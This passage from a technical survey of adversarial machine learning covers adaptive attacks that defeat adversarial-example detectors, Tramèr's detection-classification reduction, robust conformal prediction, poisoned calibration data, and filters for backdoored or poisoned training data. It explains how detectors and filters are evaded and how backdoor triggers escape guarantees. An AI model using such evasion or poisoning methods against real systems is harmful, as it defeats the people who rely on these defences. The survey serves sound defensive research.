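where ℓ is small once the classifier returns the attacker's chosen class, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. Where the detector was a second network with output D, positive for "adversarial", they treated the detector's verdict as an additional class with the score (D + 1) × (top class score). If the top class score is 5, then D = 0.2 gives the additional class a score of 6, so it wins and the image counts as detected. D = −0.2 gives it a score of 4, and the image passes. The usual attack on this combined classifier finds images that fool both networks.

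The table compares attackers who do not know about the detector with attackers who do. For the informed attacker, it shows how much the average l2 size of a successful change had to grow.

| Detector | Uninformed attacks detected | Change needed without the detector | Change needed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional class for adversarial examples (MNIST) | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network reading inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
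| Dropout uncertainty (MNIST) | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty (CIFAR-10) | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Dropout uncertainty was the most effective of the ten detectors, but the informed attack still succeeded 98% of the time, and the changes remained invisible on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt had failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the attacks, but this turned out to be very weak evidence that it would withstand a better attack. The uncertainty depends on softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no value of the weight c balanced the terms in the attack's objective. They then dropped the uncertainty score from the attack and instead sampled several networks with different neurons switched off, looking for an image that all of them assigned to the same wrong class. Because the networks agreed, the uncertainty was low.

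Secrecy did not help much either. An attacker who trained a substitute model on separate data succeeded against the additional-class detector 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those required by a comparable attack on the undefended network.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the dataset. One looked for unusual patterns in an image's principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most and least. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels are nearly always zero and ordinary attacks changed them. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and clean images.

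An attacker can also corrupt a model's confidence without changing any of its predicted labels, as Galil and El-Yaniv demonstrated in 2021. Their attack moves correctly classified images towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified images away from it. Suppose a system classifies 90 of 100 images correctly with 95% confidence and the other 10 wrongly with 70% confidence, and sends any prediction below 90% confidence to a person. It handles only the 90 correct cases itself. If an attack lowers confidence in the correct predictions to 60% and raises it in the wrong ones to 99%, the system handles only the 10 errors itself. Its accuracy across all 100 images is still 90%, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the attack.

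A certificate for the predicted class does not prevent this attack, because the class never changes. Limiting the network's sensitivity offers some protection, because a small change to the image can then only slightly change the gaps between the network's class scores.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that, if computing time does not matter, a defence that can reject altered images is robust within at most twice the radius achievable by one that must classify them correctly.

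Call a detector robust for an image x at radius ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. It can serve as a robust classifier at radius ε/2. Given an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the class it gives that input.

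The search must succeed, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any accepted input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the detector classifies it correctly. The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. If a paper gave only separate error rates, he subtracted all of them from 100% to get a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, raised false alarms on 20% and missed 19% of attacks, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. He then compared each claim with the robust accuracy of the best classifier available at half the radius.

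| Dataset | Year of detector | Radius | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 2.9 (l2) | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 4.0 (l2) | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 (Mahalanobis distance) | 20/255 (l-infinity) | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 8/255 (l-infinity) | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 2017 | 10/255 (l-infinity) | 76% | 30% |

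The results for twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known, though none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. One paper claimed 74% for an MNIST detector at a radius larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of another class. At that radius, an attacker could replace one digit with another.

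The best current CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy at 8/255, so by this check, a detector with higher reported accuracy at 16/255 implies a new record in robust classification.

The reduction does not provide a usable classifier, since searching a norm ball for an accepted input is as intractable as finding the worst adversarial example. Nor does it prove that the twelve claims are false, because robust classification might become easier with unlimited computing time at prediction. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the evidence suggests that the bottleneck is data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and fails only on new ones, and the constructed classifier uses no more training data than the detector. The proof also requires a distance measure in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε, a condition that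 the usual measure of patch size does not meet. It concerns altered versions of familiar images, so it sets no limit on detecting a photograph of a car among photographs of animals.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts a prediction only if no input within ε/2 would get a different class. If an image and its altered version are at most ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both, so the detector cannot accept them with different classes. A certified classifier can do this in practice by rejecting every input it cannot certify. For example, the largest LipNeXt certifies and correctly classifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255. As a detector, it would protect those images against changes of up to 216/255, but it would reject or misclassify the other 44.2% even without an attack.

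Results for certified defences closely match this pattern. Tramèr compared a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 4/255 with a separately designed certified detector that reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those radii, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

### Certified low confidence

An attacker may also start from an unfamiliar image, such as a texture, and alter it until an animal classifier confidently reports a cat. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues used interval bound propagation to limit the confidence that such changes can produce. For each pair of classes, interval bounds give an upper limit uᵢⱼ on the difference zᵢ − zⱼ for all images in an l-infinity ball around the unfamiliar image. The probability of class i anywhere in the ball is then at most

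1 / ( 1 + Σ exp(−uᵢⱼ) ), summed over all other classes j,

and the largest of these values over all i limits the confidence. With ten classes and every uᵢⱼ equal to 0.5, no image in the ball can get more than 15.5% confidence. With limits of 3, the bound is 69%, which is not much use. Training therefore minimises the bound on a large collection of unfamiliar images while the network learns to classify the familiar ones.

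Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained useful upper bounds on a network's confidence for kinds of unfamiliar images that were not in the training collection, with little loss of clean accuracy. Certified classification reduces clean accuracy much more, probably because it requires a network to stay confident and correct throughout a ball around each input, whereas low confidence only requires nearly equal class scores. They also computed an AUROC by giving each unfamiliar image the highest confidence that the bounds allow. No attack within the radius can push the detector's AUROC on those test images below this figure.

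The bound applies only around the images it was computed for. A different unfamiliar image may get high confidence without any alteration, and Fang and colleagues' result means that good bounds on one collection of images cannot ensure good bounds on all others. The bound also does not prevent someone from altering a familiar image so that the model assigns it to another class.

*Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, 2021) extends robustness certificates to networks that have a probability distribution over their weights. Ordinary verifiers cannot handle these networks, because each draw of the weights gives a different network. One guarantee bounds the probability that a randomly drawn network is robust around an input, and another covers the decision made by averaging over all the networks. The best certified accuracies were about 75% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and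 50% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. The standard MTL-IBP network, which has fixed weights, reaches 66.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius of 2/255.

### Did the detectors of 2026 face adaptive attacks?

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive attacks in *USAD*. USAD tests whether a batch of recent inputs comes from the same source as a reference set of clean images. It compares how widely the image features spread in each set and how much each image's features vary when small random noise is added to the image, then combines the two comparisons into one statistic. To set the threshold, it repeatedly pools and reshuffles the two sets and recomputes the statistic. With 99 reshuffles and a false-alarm limit of 5%, it raises an alarm only if at most four reshuffles produce a value at least as large as the original.

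This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per batch, provided that clean inputs come from the same source as the reference set. With batches of ten, that allows one false alarm per 200 harmless inputs on average. A harmless change of source can also set off the alarm. USAD has no corresponding guarantee of detecting an attack of a given size.

Zhou and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network at 4/255. Their adaptive attack used projected gradient descent to raise the classifier's error and lower the detector's statistic at the same time. The table shows the share of fully adversarial batches that each detector caught:

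| Batch size | Feature spread alone: ordinary / adaptive | Response to noise alone: ordinary / adaptive | USAD: ordinary / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% / 18.6% | 48.6% / 38.8% | 100% / 81.8% |
| 20 | 100% / 32.6% | 82.8% / 71.4% | 100% / 99.8% |
| 50 | 100% / 61.4% | 100% / 91.4% | 100% / 100% |

The feature-spread test failed under the adaptive attack. USAD did much better, but only against the kind of attack that had not worked on dropout until Carlini and Wagner changed the attack's objective. There may also be a better objective for attacking USAD.

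An attacker can also hide adversarial images among ordinary traffic. In batches of 50, with attacks not designed to evade it, USAD caught 90.0% of batches that were 60% clean but only 35.0% of those that were 80% clean. Ten adversarial images among forty harmless ones would therefore escape about two times out of three. Tramèr's reduction does not apply to batch tests because they do not identify which images are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues accept this limitation and present USAD as a monitor that can trigger stricter checks.

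AEGIS judges single images and has three stages. A network trained on known attacks first assigns the image to one of six categories: clean or one of five kinds of attack. The system then makes ten randomly transformed copies and measures how much the classifier's predictions and features vary. A final classifier turns these measurements into non-negative amounts of evidence e₁, …, e₆ for the six categories, and reports its ignorance as

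u = 6 / ( 6 + e₁ + … + e₆ ).

With no evidence u is 1, and with a total of 54 it is 0.1.

Boughdiri and colleagues report an average AUROC of 91.8% on Tiny ImageNet, ranging from 96.1% for a single gradient step to 88.3% for geometric changes. They also tested attacks transferred from other networks (88.2% to 91.2%) and an unseen combination of projected gradient descent with rotation and scaling (86.5%). They assume an attacker with full access to the classifier, but report no attack that also tries to evade the detector, and they list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks. An obvious first test for AEGIS would be an attack that averages the gradient over many random transformations, as Athalye and colleagues did against random resizing. They also say that the final classifier in AEGIS learned only from clean images, which leaves unclear how it could have learned the five attack categories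 without examples of them.

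## Conformal prediction: label sets with a guaranteed error rate

USAD limits its false alarms by checking how a measured value ranks among reshuffled ones. *Conformal prediction* uses a similar ranking argument to give a classifier a guaranteed error rate. It replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the *coverage*. Vovk and colleagues set out the theory in a 2005 book. Most work on classifiers uses the split version, which works with any trained model without retraining.

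### Split conformal prediction, step by step

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training (the calibration set).
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which is high if the true label fits the model's prediction badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed error rate. This score is the threshold q.
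4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels with a score of at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the set includes every label that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. An image with 55% for cat, 30% for dog and 15% for fox gets the set {cat, dog}, and one with 97% for cat gets {cat}.

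The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. If there are no ties, the score of the new input's true label is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked together with the 99 calibration scores. It is at most q exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise the coverage.

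The position depends on n + 1 because the new score is ranked along with the n calibration scores. The 89th smallest score, which is about 90% of the way through the 99, would guarantee only 89% coverage. The lowest error rate that 99 examples can guarantee is 1%, with the largest calibration score as the threshold. For any lower rate, the set has to contain every label.

### What the guarantee leaves out

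The 90% is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets, so coverage can be much lower for a small group of inputs. The true coverage also varies between calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, it varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which falls to 0.3 points with 9,999 examples.

A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its sets are large. If the scores carry no information about the label, about nine labels in ten pass the threshold, so a set for an ImageNet photograph contains around 900 of the 1,000 classes. Researchers therefore judge these methods by average set size as well as coverage. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) points out that this average can mislead. A method that returns a single label for half the photographs and all 1,000 for the rest averages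 about 500 labels per set, yet it is more useful than one that always returns 100.

The guarantee also fails when new inputs come from a different source than the calibration data, and an attacker can break exchangeability deliberately. In the example with a threshold of 0.8, an attacker can remove the true label from the set by pushing its probability below 20%. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with projected gradient descent, coverage fell far below 90%, even when the changes were too small to notice.

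An attacker can also leave the true label in the set and add many wrong ones. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) designed such an attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*. It changes the image so that as many labels as possible score about as well as the true one, and the attacker does not need to know the defender's error rate. If a system sends every image with more than one label to a person, this attack could overload the reviewers without violating the coverage guarantee.

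### Enlarging the sets to survive an attack

*Robust conformal prediction* keeps the coverage guarantee for every change within a norm ball. For each label y, it computes a lower bound on the nonconformity score over the ball around the input x,

s_low(x, y) ≤ s(x′, y) for every x′ within ε of x,

and returns all labels with s_low(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the ordinary set for a clean image contains the true label, so its score is at most q. An attacker then moves the image by up to ε. The clean image lies within ε of the altered one, so the lower bound computed around the altered image is no higher than the clean score, and the true label stays in the set. The ordinary set contains the true label for at least 90% of clean images on average, so coverage under attack is also at least 90%. The sets are larger than the ordinary ones because using the lower bound also admits wrong labels.

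The defender can instead do the extra work during calibration, by replacing each calibration score with an upper bound over the ball around its input before taking the threshold. New inputs then need only their ordinary scores.

The ball around the altered input has to contain the clean input, which doesn't happen automatically under every threat model. For example, if an attacker may delete up to three items from a list and add one, a defender who starts from the altered list has to consider adding up to three items and deleting one.

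### The first method and its flaws

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) obtains the bound from randomised smoothing. Its method, RSCP, averages a label's score over noisy copies of the image and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. By the smoothing theorem, moving the image by ε changes the result by at most ε/σ, so RSCP raises the threshold by ε/σ.

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the threshold rises by 0.5 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. If the original threshold is an average score of 0.80, the new one is Φ(0.84 + 0.5) = 0.91. A label then needs an average probability of 9% to enter the set, instead of 20%.

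The theorem applies to the exact average over all possible noise, but the software estimates that average from a finite sample. RSCP did not account for the estimation error, so its guarantee was invalid in practice, although *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that RSCP's results had looked sound in experiments. Yan and colleagues repaired the proof in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024). Their version, RSCP+, adds a margin for the estimation error and raises the threshold further to allow for the chance that an estimate falls outside its margin.

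The margins can be large. With 100 noisy copies and a failure probability of one in a thousand, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a margin of 0.19. In the example, the set would have to include every label with an average score of up to 0.91 + 0.19 = 1.10. No score exceeds 1, so the set contains every label. RSCP+ often returns all the labels for this reason. With 10,000 copies, the margin falls to 0.02 and the limit to 0.93.

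Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, found a mistake in another theorem by Gendler and colleagues, which was meant to bound how far an attack can reduce the coverage of unenlarged sets. The theorem used the same calibration data to set the threshold and to estimate the coverage, so the estimate could be too high. A later paper had repeated the mistake.

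The remedy is to use a second set of held-out examples to count how many true labels would stay in the ordinary label sets under the worst attack, and then subtract a margin for chance. With 5,000 examples and a failure probability of one in ten thousand, if 80% of the true labels stay in, the guaranteed coverage is about 77%. The guarantee holds for all attack sizes at once, so a user can keep the small ordinary sets and still know how much coverage an attack of a given size can remove.

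### Bounds from verifiers and Lipschitz constants

Methods that use verifiers or Lipschitz constants need no sampling. VRCP, the method in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, uses a neural-network verifier to bound the scores. It works for any norm the verifier supports, including l-infinity, but only on networks small enough to verify. Massena and colleagues could not run it on ImageNet.

Their own method, lip-rcp, uses networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. The score is

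s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid( (f_y(x) − b) / T ),

where f_y is the class score, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and b and T are constants. The steepest slope of the sigmoid is 1/4, so if the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, moving the image by ε changes s by at most ε/(4T). With ε = 0.02 and T = 0.1, this is 0.05, and a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.85. The correction is the same for every image, so the method takes hardly any longer than ordinary conformal prediction.

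Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp with CAS on ImageNet, with a target coverage of 90% at an l2 radius of 0.02. CAS, from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), is a smoothing method that uses the full distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average.

| Method | Average set size | Coverage without attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, 1,024 noisy copies | 1,000 labels | 100% | 7.92 seconds |
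| lip-rcp | 111 labels | 97.4% | 0.012 seconds |

The coverage is above 90% because the enlarged sets also contain the true label for many clean images where the ordinary sets would miss it. CAS returned every label, but the test gave it few noisy copies, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that CAS's sets grow sharply below about 2,000 copies. A set of 111 labels is also of limited use, and the radius is tiny, because changing every value of the photograph by one step out of 255 is a change 76 times as large.

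### From 10,000 noisy copies to one

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, converts each noisy score to a pass or fail. A noisy copy of the input passes for a label if its nonconformity score for that label is at most t, and the label set includes the label if at least a share p of the copies pass. For example, the designer can fix p at 60% and choose the smallest t for which the label sets of at least 90 of the 99 calibration examples include the true label.

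If σ = 0.5, the smoothing theorem guarantees that an attack of size 0.25 cannot reduce a share of 60% to below 40%. BinCP therefore accepts every label that passes on at least 40% of the copies. This limit is the same for all images, so BinCP needs only one certificate, whereas earlier methods computed at least one for each calibration or test image. Estimating a share of yes-or-no answers also allows smaller margins of error. On CIFAR-10, about 150 noisy copies are enough to produce small label sets, compared with about 10,000 for earlier smoothing methods.

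Zargarbashi and colleagues then reduced the number to one. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, and otherwise follows the ordinary procedure with a stricter target. If the noisy images have coverage c, an attack of size r can reduce it to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a coverage of 90% could fall to 78%. To keep 90% under attack, the target has to be

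Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.25/0.5 ) = 96.3%.

With 99 calibration examples, the threshold becomes the 97th smallest score instead of the 90th.

The smoothing theorem limits the loss of coverage for each image separately, while conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage, so the proof needs one more step. Suppose half the images are covered for every draw of the noise and the other half for 80% of the draws, which gives an average of 90%. Under attack, the first half stay at 100% and the second half fall to no less than 63%, so the average is at least 82%, which is above the 78% in the formula. Because the formula's curve bends upwards, the guaranteed average under attack is always at least as high when coverage varies between images as when every image has the same coverage.

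The table gives results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 90% guaranteed coverage under attack:

| l2 radius | Set size, σ = 0.25 | Coverage without attack | Set size, σ = 0.5 | Coverage without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.2 | 93.6% | 2.7 | 92.1% |
| 0.12 | 2.6 | 96.1% | 2.9 | 93.7% |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 99.0% | 3.7 | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 100% | 5.3 | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

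At a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.5, the label sets contain all ten classes and are therefore useless, because the calibration set is too small. With a target of 99.7% and about 205 calibration images, the threshold should be the 206th smallest of 205 scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and every label is included. About 370 images would have been enough for a finite threshold, though the sets might still have been large.

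On ImageNet at a radius of 0.06, RCP1's sets contain 14 labels on average, and 63% of them have at most ten. Their average size is an eighth of that of lip-rcp's sets at three times the radius. This comparison is rough because the two methods use different networks, but Zargarbashi and colleagues also report that RCP1 produces smaller sets than lip-rcp and VRCP on CIFAR-10.

With one noisy copy of each image, RCP1 produces sets about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies. With a large diffusion model and vision transformer, processing 1,000 ImageNet photographs takes 33 seconds with one copy each and 71 minutes with 128. BinCP remains the better choice when computing time is plentiful, because its sets shrink as the number of copies grows and vary less when the same image is processed twice.

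### Staying covered and being covered on average

RCP1 is so cheap partly because it promises less. For the earlier robust methods, the guarantee is

P( y is in the set for every x′ within r of x ) ≥ 90%.

If the ordinary set for a clean image contains the true label, the robust set for each altered version contains it too, apart from sampling errors in the smoothing methods. For RCP1, the guarantee is

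P( y is in the set for x′ ) ≥ 90%, for any x′ within r of x.

This probability includes the random noise that the system adds. An attack can reduce an image's coverage from 80% of noise draws to 63%, and images with higher coverage make up the difference.

The noise must therefore be new and unpredictable each time. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that an attacker can break the coverage if the noise is fixed. Even with fresh noise, if the set for an altered image misses the true label in 10% of draws, an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one miss. RCP1 suits a system that handles each image once and has to limit its overall error rate. If a single miss could be disastrous, the stronger guarantee is safer, although it too allows the sets for up to 10% of images to miss the true label from the start.

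Some methods have even weaker guarantees. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues proposed one that covers only a chosen share of the changes drawn from a specified random distribution. This is reasonable for accidental noise, but an attacker can search for the changes it leaves uncovered.

In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) calibrate on images they have attacked themselves. This raises the threshold, and in their experiments coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90% over a range of attack strengths. But the calibration and test images are exchangeable only if the real attacker uses the same attack at the same strength. Qian and Xing used a single gradient step for both the calibration and test attacks, so their results give little assurance against a stronger attack. They also report that RSCP lost its coverage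 on CIFAR-100 under an l-infinity attack of 8/255. An l2 ball would need a radius of 1.74 to contain that attack, so this failure probably lies outside RSCP's threat model.

### Other losses and exact invariance

*Conformal risk control* extends the method to losses other than missing a label, such as the share of a pedestrian's pixels that a mask fails to cover. A robust version normally requires finding the worst loss within the norm ball for each calibration example, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes as its own certification problem. RCP1 avoids this by bounding the average loss directly. In a test on street scenes, with an allowed average loss of 15% and a radius of 0.06, the pedestrian mask grew from 18.9% to 25.2% of the image, while pedestrians occupied only 1.6%. The test used 100 calibration images and a single run.

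The sets need not grow if the attack cannot affect the score. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) takes this approach to detecting network attacks, where attackers control only some features of the traffic. For example, if an attacker could only add padding to messages, the attack would not change a score that ignored padding, and the ordinary coverage guarantee would still hold exactly. The approach is hard to apply to photographs, because an attacker within a norm ball can change every pixel.

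### Poisoned calibration data

All these guarantees for altered inputs assume clean calibration data. If an attacker replaces the k highest of the 99 scores in the earlier example with very low ones, the 90th smallest score becomes the one that was in position 90 − k. Five altered examples therefore reduce coverage to about 85%, and twenty to about 70%. If the attacker instead replaces ten low scores with extremely high ones, only 89 genuine scores remain, so the 90th smallest is one of the attacker's and every set contains all the labels.

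A defender who knows that at most five examples are altered can use the 95th smallest score as the threshold. Altering five examples changes the rank of any other score by at most five, so this threshold is at least as high as the one the unaltered examples would give, which restores the 90% guarantee. But an attacker then needs only five extremely high scores, instead of ten, to make every set include all the labels.

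Certificates can be tighter if the attacker can alter each example only by a limited amount. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* gives guarantees for calibration data with altered inputs or altered labels. With lip-rcp, if altering the calibration images can change each score by at most 0.05, the threshold can also change by at most 0.05, so adding 0.05 to the threshold restores the guarantee. If the attacker can alter new images by the same amount, the defender adds another 0.05.

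The ordinary guarantee still holds when the training data is poisoned, provided that the calibration data is clean and new inputs come from the same source. The proof applies to any model, and a damaged one produces larger sets. The guarantee does not cover inputs with a backdoor trigger, because they are not exchangeable with calibration examples that lack it, so the sets can miss the true label every time the trigger appears. Scholten and Günnemann (2025) address poisoned training data by combining the predictions of several models, each trained on a separate part of the data, so that a few poisoned examples can affect only a few of the models.

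## Filtering suspicious examples out of the training data

Data sanitisation tries to remove poisoned examples before training, unlike conformal prediction, which does not repair a poisoned model. Most filters score each training example by how unusual it looks and discard the highest-scoring examples in each class, leaving the rest for training. The reasoning is that poisoned examples must differ from ordinary data to change what a model learns.

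### Scores for single examples

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters on tasks with two classes. If μ_y is the average of all training examples with label y, the scores for an example x are:

- class centre: the distance ‖x − μ_y‖;
- slab: |(μ₁ − μ₂)·(x − μ_y)|, which counts only deviations along the line between the two class centres;
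- loss: how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example;
- nearest neighbours: the distance to the fifth-nearest training example;
- singular value decomposition (SVD): the part of x that lies outside the data's main directions of variation.

The scores can rank the same examples differently. Suppose the class centres are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and two examples of the first class are at (0, 3) and (2.5, 0). Their distances from their own class's centre are 3 and 2.5, but their slab scores are 0 and 10. The example at (2.5, 0) is closer to the other class's centre than to its own, so it moves the boundary between the classes more.

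Deep k-NN uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distance. It flags an example whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours, as described in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026). Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, but most backdoor examples have an unusually low one early in training, because the trigger is easy to learn. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, therefore tested a filter that treats low loss after five passes through the data as suspicious. A defender who does not know the attack cannot know whether to remove the examples with the highest loss or those with the lowest.

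Rejection on negative impact (RONI) directly measures how much a training example harms the model. Nelson and colleagues proposed it against their own attacks on SpamBayes. It trains a spam filter with and without a candidate message and compares the two filters on labelled messages. In their tests it caught the dictionary attack but not the focused one, which does harm only on a single email that the defender has not yet received. RONI also misses backdoors, because the labelled messages do not contain the trigger. It requires trusted test data and extra training runs for every candidate.

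Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks for suspicious examples using the values inside a trained network. Suppose the speed-limit class contains real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow sticker. Because the network uses different features to give them the same label, their values in its late layers tend to form separate groups. The method splits each class into two clusters and treats a small, clearly separate cluster as suspicious.

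### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction that separates the poison from the rest of its class:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the feature vector R(xᵢ) of every example and subtract the class average R̂.
3. Make the centred vectors the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v, the direction in which the features vary most.
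4. Give each example the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̂)·v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new network on the rest.

For example, suppose a class has two clean images at each of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in feature space, and two poisoned images at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). The squared deviations add up to 48 in the first coordinate and 8 in the second, so v points along the first. The poisoned images score 16 and the clean ones 4 or 0. A defender who expects two poisoned images removes the three with the highest scores, which are both poisoned images and one clean one.

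The method works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the distance between the average clean and poisoned features, and σ² the largest variance of either group in any direction. The gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins their averages. If this is much larger than σ², v nearly follows that line. Tran and colleagues' condition is

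Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

For small ε, some threshold then has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones below it. The condition requires Δ to be at least 11σ with 5% poison and at least 24σ with 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at smaller distances. Rarer poison is harder to find, and it can be just as harmful. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports attacks that always succeeded with only 1% poison.

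In Tran and colleagues' experiments, the filter often removed all the poison. A network retrained on the remaining data then misclassified images with the trigger at a rate within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. However, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose features hardly differ from those of clean images in the same class. When given the class that contained the 100 poisoned images, the filter flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, and for the best pair it found about half.

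### Whitening

The top direction can also be one in which clean data naturally varies. Suppose the second coordinate of the clean images in the example is 10 or −10 instead of 1 or −1. The squared deviations in the second coordinate then add up to 800, so v points along that coordinate. The poisoned images score 0 and the clean ones score 100, so the filter removes only clean images.

SPECTRE, a later method, first *whitens* the features, rescaling them so that clean data varies equally in every direction. In the example, this divides the second coordinate by 10, and the poison stands out again. But the defender has only the mixed data. If whitening uses the variances of all ten images, both directions have the same total variance afterwards and neither stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that filtering can then fail to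 reduce the poisoned share at all. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean variances with a robust method that limits the influence of a small group of outlying examples. Its final score combines several directions of high variance, with the most weight on the strongest.

SPECTRE is also unreliable against some attacks. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests it on training sets compressed into a few synthetic images. On the STL10 image dataset, SPECTRE's accuracy at detecting poisoned examples never exceeded 50%.

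### An upper limit on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage any poison could do after passing a given filter. Their attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds εn examples to n clean ones. Let F be the set of examples that the filter accepts, D_c the clean data, D_p the poison, and L the total loss. They bound

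M = max over D_p in F of [ min over θ of L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)/n ].

The attacker chooses the poison to make the loss as large as possible, and training then chooses the weights θ that make it as small as possible. The loss after training therefore cannot exceed the loss of any other weights on the same data. For fixed weights, the worst poison consists of copies of the one accepted example with the highest loss ℓ. This gives, for every θ,

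M ≤ L(θ; D_c)/n + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y), with the maximum over all (x, y) in F.

Suppose some weights have an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of 2 on the worst accepted example. With 3% poison, M is at most 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09. The loss used in the experiments is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the trained model gets at most 9% of the clean training data wrong. The algorithm searches for the lowest bound by alternating between finding the worst accepted example and updating the weights. The examples it finds also form an attack, which shows how close the bound is to the true worst case.

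The bound assumes that test data resembles the training data and that discarding unusual clean examples hardly affects the model. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The bound limits only the average loss, so a model can stay well within it even if a backdoor makes the model fail on inputs with a trigger.

The filter also has to be fixed by clean data. If its class centres come from the mixed data, each poisoned example can change which others the filter accepts, and the worst case no longer reduces to copies of one example. An attacker can use this to shift a centre, which rotates the slab until it admits points far on the wrong side of the other class. The table shows error rates for a combined centre-and-slab filter, with the certified limit in brackets:

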